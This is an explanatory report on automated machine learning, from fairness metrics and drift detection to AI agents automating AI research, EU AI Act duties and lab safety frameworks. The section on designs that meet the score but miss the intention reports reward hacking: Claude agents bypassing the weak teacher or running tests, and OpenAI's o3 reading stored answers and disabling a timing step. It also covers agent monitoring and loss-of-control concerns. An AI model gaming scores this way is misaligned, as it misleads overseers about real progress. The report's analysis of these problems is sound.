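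The hospital also has to choose what to measure. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, explain two common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of patients in each group. Equalised odds requires it to catch the same share of those in each group who will miss their appointments, and to wrongly flag the same share of those who will come. Suppose 20% of younger patients and 10% of older ones miss their appointments. A perfect predictor would flag exactly those patients, which would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity.

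Weerts and colleagues, who include researchers from Freiburg and Eindhoven, conclude that fairness cannot be automated, but that AutoML can help people work on it. A program can quickly train models under several definitions of fairness, so a hospital's staff can compare the consequences before deciding what they consider fair. Another hospital can rerun the search, since the first hospital's model might not be fair there.

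They object that AutoML mostly covers choosing and training a model, while unfairness can enter at any stage, from defining the problem to using the predictions. For example, patients flagged by the no-show predictor benefit if the hospital phones them, but wait longer if it double-books their appointments. The fairness gap is the same size in both cases, but a different group is worse off.

Reducing computation is a simpler goal to add. In *Frugal Machine Learning* (2021), Evchenko, Vanschoren and colleagues looked for methods that could run on a smartwatch. The colleagues included Hoos and two Inria researchers, but the paper doesn't acknowledge TAILOR's grant, so it counts as work by the same groups rather than as TAILOR output. The team compared 103 algorithms on 517 datasets, using default settings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above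 a random negative one.

On one dataset, a large collection of decision trees had the highest AUC but took more than 100 seconds to train and run. HyperPipes, a very simple method, finished almost instantly, but its AUC was about 0.87, roughly 0.12 lower. Both were on the Pareto front, and the right choice would be different for a watch than for a data centre.

Evchenko and colleagues also combined the two goals into a single score:

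frugality = P − w · R / (1 + R)

P is the AUC, R is the running time in milliseconds, and w is the importance of saving time. The formula's time penalty reaches 0.99w after a tenth of a second and never exceeds w, so the score barely distinguishes a running time of a tenth of a second from one of 100 seconds. A Pareto front keeps that difference visible, which is a good reason to show users the front as well as a score.

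### Adapting to change

Eindhoven's task in TAILOR was to build systems that keep learning. AutoML researchers had long assumed that the data would stay the same. *Towards AutoML in the presence of Drift* (2019) claims to be the first study of AutoML on changing data and calls its results far from conclusive.

Such a system first has to tell drift from bad luck. Suppose the hospital's predictor was wrong for 10% of appointments at launch. Over the next n appointments, chance alone makes the error rate vary with a standard deviation of

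√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

For 400 appointments, the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If the program raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm comes when the error rate reaches 14.5%. With 100 appointments, the standard deviation is 3 points and the alarm comes at 19%. Waiting for more appointments lets the program detect a smaller decline, but leaves the hospital with bad predictions for longer.

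After an alarm, the program can retrain the same pipeline on recent records, which takes the least computation. This might be enough after the move to video calls, since a new decision tree could stop using distance. If it isn't, the program can search for a new configuration, starting from the current one or from scratch. Searching from scratch takes more computation but may find a method that suits the new data better.

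In *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, Celik and Vanschoren (2020) tested six strategies for adapting several kinds of AutoML to drift. These included Bayesian optimisation and genetic programming, which builds new pipelines by varying and recombining good ones. They used both real data and artificial data with different types of drift. Joaquin Vanschoren works at Eindhoven, but the paper came out in June 2020, three months before TAILOR began, so it isn't a result of the project. The work package's slides and the AutoAI chapter of the draft roadmap include no TAILOR experiment on drift.

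Pretrained tabular models have since made it easier to respond to such a change, because the hospital can replace old records with recent ones without training a model. It still has to notice the change and decide which records are out of date.

A useful predictor can also cause what looks like drift. If staff phone every patient the model flags, and most of them then keep their appointments, the records will show many false alarms. A supervisor using those records would retrain the model to treat these patients as reliable, and staff would stop phoning them. To prevent this, the hospital could record the calls and include them in the model, or leave a few flagged patients uncalled as a comparison group.

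## AI agents that build AI, and who is responsible for the result

The searches described so far all choose from designs that people laid out in advance. Auto-WEKA could try any combination of its 786 hyperparameters, but it couldn't add another. An AI agent has no such list. It is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code and reading the results. An agent asked to improve the hospital's no-show predictor might work like this:

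1. Write a program that trains a model on the appointment records.
2. Run it, and read the validation score or the error message.
3. Change the program. The change could be a new setting, but also a new column, such as how many appointments the patient has missed before, or a completely different method.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and repeat.

This resembles Bayesian optimisation, which also uses past trials to choose the next one. It differs in the third step, where the agent writes the alternatives itself, drawing on the code and papers in its training data. Hoos's programming by optimization relied on programmers to write them. An agent can also read column names, so it might reject "reason for absence", which a search guided only by scores would always use.

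### What agents can do

This freedom doesn't always beat a good search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Fabio Ferreira, Frank Hutter and colleagues compared both kinds of method at tuning the training of a small language model, with the same computing budget. Classical optimisers consistently did better when the methods were limited to a fixed set of hyperparameters. An agent that could edit the training code closed much of the gap. The best results came from a hybrid, in which a classical optimiser passed its running estimate of where good settings lay to a language model. The code-editing agent used an open model with 27 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the comparison probably understates what agents can do.

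Anthropic tested stronger agents on a research problem in April 2026. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and s is its performance after training on the teacher's answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports. Nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 97% in five days for about $18,000.

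Their best method recovered 94% on new mathematics problems but only 47% on coding problems. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Part of the 97% had come from fitting the test problem, much as Auto-WEKA's lead shrank on data that its search had not used.

That problem suited agents because a computer could score every attempt. Researchers also have to decide what to try when no score is available. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

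### How much of AI research is automated

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
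3. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model graded the result on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Over 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

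The 26% depends on how Anthropic divided and weighted the work, and on one Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did. The grader may overlook the same errors as the models it grades. These factors are less likely to explain the rise since February, provided Anthropic measured both months in the same way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data, partly to monitor such figures.

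The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied that question at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to a summary by Globaia. Most of that came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

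Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

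### Who answers for a design that no person chose

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, the provider is usually responsible. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The definition doesn't depend on how the system was designed. If a hospital has an agent build a system for its own use, the hospital is the provider, and it can't pass that role to the agent.

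The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A no-show predictor that prompts phone calls probably isn't one, but a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency is. Its provider has to produce technical documentation covering:

- the steps taken to develop the system, including any use of other companies' tools or pretrained systems
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
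- what the system is meant to optimise
- any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements

An automated search can produce much of this record by logging every configuration and its score, which shows why one design beat another. People have to explain why the hospital chose that score and why it accepted one more point of error for a smaller fairness gap, because the log doesn't contain those reasons. An agent can write an explanation for each change, but the provider shouldn't assume it is accurate.

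The Act also requires human oversight of the system while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. This duty does not require a person to have approved each step of the design, so an automatically designed triage system could meet it, provided the nurses who use the system can recognise and reject a bad ranking.

TAILOR's goal of systems that adapt themselves raises a further problem, because a provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the rules before putting it into service and again after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so monthly retraining within stated limits could go ahead without a new assessment. If an agent is free to replace the whole method, its changes would be much harder to describe in advance.

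The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Legal responsibility is of limited use if the responsible people can't understand or change the design. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, argue that AutoML should remove the need for human involvement but still allow it. Many tools didn't show how they had built a model, which made users less willing to trust the results and kept them from adding knowledge that would have improved the model. Khuat and colleagues expected that defining the problem would be the last part of the work to need people.

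AutoML Co-Designer, a Hannover-based project with a proof-of-concept grant from the European Research Council, responds to this criticism. According to CORDIS's *Bringing humans back into automated AI design*, it will build a prototype platform on which developers can steer a search, add domain knowledge and get explanations of the results. At the hospital, a developer could exclude the "reason for absence" column and tell the program to favour models that run quickly.

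The project's stated case is mainly the commercial one that rigid tools sideline expert developers and slow them down. The project is also designed for developers, so it would do little for the receptionist TAILOR wanted to help. TAILOR had already called for this kind of human input in its draft roadmap, which anticipated the later work well on this point.

People who use agents still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The AI Act's documentation duty covers both kinds of decision, so a provider who decided only what to do still has to account for the agent's decisions about how to do it.

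### When a design meets the score and misses the intention

In Anthropic's experiment with nine Claude agents, the agents also cheated at times. The strong model was supposed to learn from the weak teacher's answers. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On a coding task, the strong model was meant to predict whether code was correct, but an agent ran the code against tests and read off the results. Both tricks raised the score without helping to answer the research question.

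Such behaviour was common in at least one earlier model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, where the task was to make a program faster, o3's code returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and stored in memory. It also disabled a step the timer needed to measure the running time properly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what a user would want, it answered no every time, so the problem wasn't simply that the model had misunderstood the task.

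Older searches also exploit flaws in the score, as the "reason for absence" column shows, but they can exploit only those that an allowed configuration happens to reach. An agent that can edit code may be able to change the test itself.

One remedy is to keep the scoring program and some of the test data where the agent can't reach them. That would have stopped o3 from reading the answer, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using the "reason for absence" column, because the hidden data contains that column too. A person who knows how the records were created has to review the design to catch that problem.

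Another remedy is to monitor what agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, and everything else depends on the automated monitors being right.

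TAILOR's roadmap covered part of this problem. It called for reliable metrics, but mainly because some goals are hard to measure. Even a reliable metric can become unreliable once agents start searching for ways to score well without achieving the goal. An AutoAI supervisor that monitored the same score wouldn't detect this.

### How fast to automate AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

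Several AI companies have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) each set two thresholds for automated AI research. The companies revise these documents often, so the table describes the 2025 versions.

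| Company | One threshold | The other threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
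| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Fully automates any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's upper threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's requires only a twofold one. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year. Its threshold therefore meant two years' growth in one, or roughly 35² (about 1,000-fold). Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number.

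METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that the company has crossed its own threshold, because METR used a later baseline (March 2024 to October 2025) and measured performance on tasks instead of effective compute. Still, the two figures are close enough that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

Researchers also disagree about how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress by making staff more productive would take gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research, a safety research group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If staff are four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling progress would take a 40-fold gain, whereas Redwood guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough. The answer depends partly on how much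 limited computing power slows research, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

METR (2026) had raised a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

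### The debate over limits

By autumn 2026, leading figures at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted some kind of slowdown. In an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that methods for aligning and monitoring models were too weak for labs to keep scaling at full speed for long (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Within days, Anthropic published its 26% estimate, which Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes as filling in the details of Amodei's plan.

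On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the more specific proposal that AI labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

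Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward as a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2, so a lower figure means a better model.

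Perplexity could miss much of what makes a model useful for research. For example, reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. As with the flawed score discussed earlier, labs could game this measure by staying within the limit while their agents became much better at research.

Constantin points out that the proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A limit that loosens only after a lab has demonstrated its safeguards would still be a constraint, so the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). But without a number and someone to enforce it, nobody can yet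 tell how much the limit would constrain labs.

Altman and Brockman don't want development to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that contains the proposal, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cites scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. It also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Wider access is another benefit. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people from every major occupation achieved what they set out to do on coding tasks. Hoos had hoped for something similar when he presented AutoAI in 2020.

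The argument for restraint is that errors could accumulate when AI systems build their successors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend, could become more frequent and less well understood "until we lose control of them". Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, though METR estimates that the company has kept speeding up its own. OpenAI says shared rules would address this kind of problem by keeping cautious labs from falling behind.

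TAILOR's roadmap offers little guidance here. It aimed to make AI expertise cheaper and more widely available, so faster automation counted as a benefit, and its three promises concern the reliability of individual systems. Restraint at the frontier need not conflict with that aim, because the proposed limits target the most capable general models. A hospital could still use a tabular model or tune its timetabling program under any of these limits.
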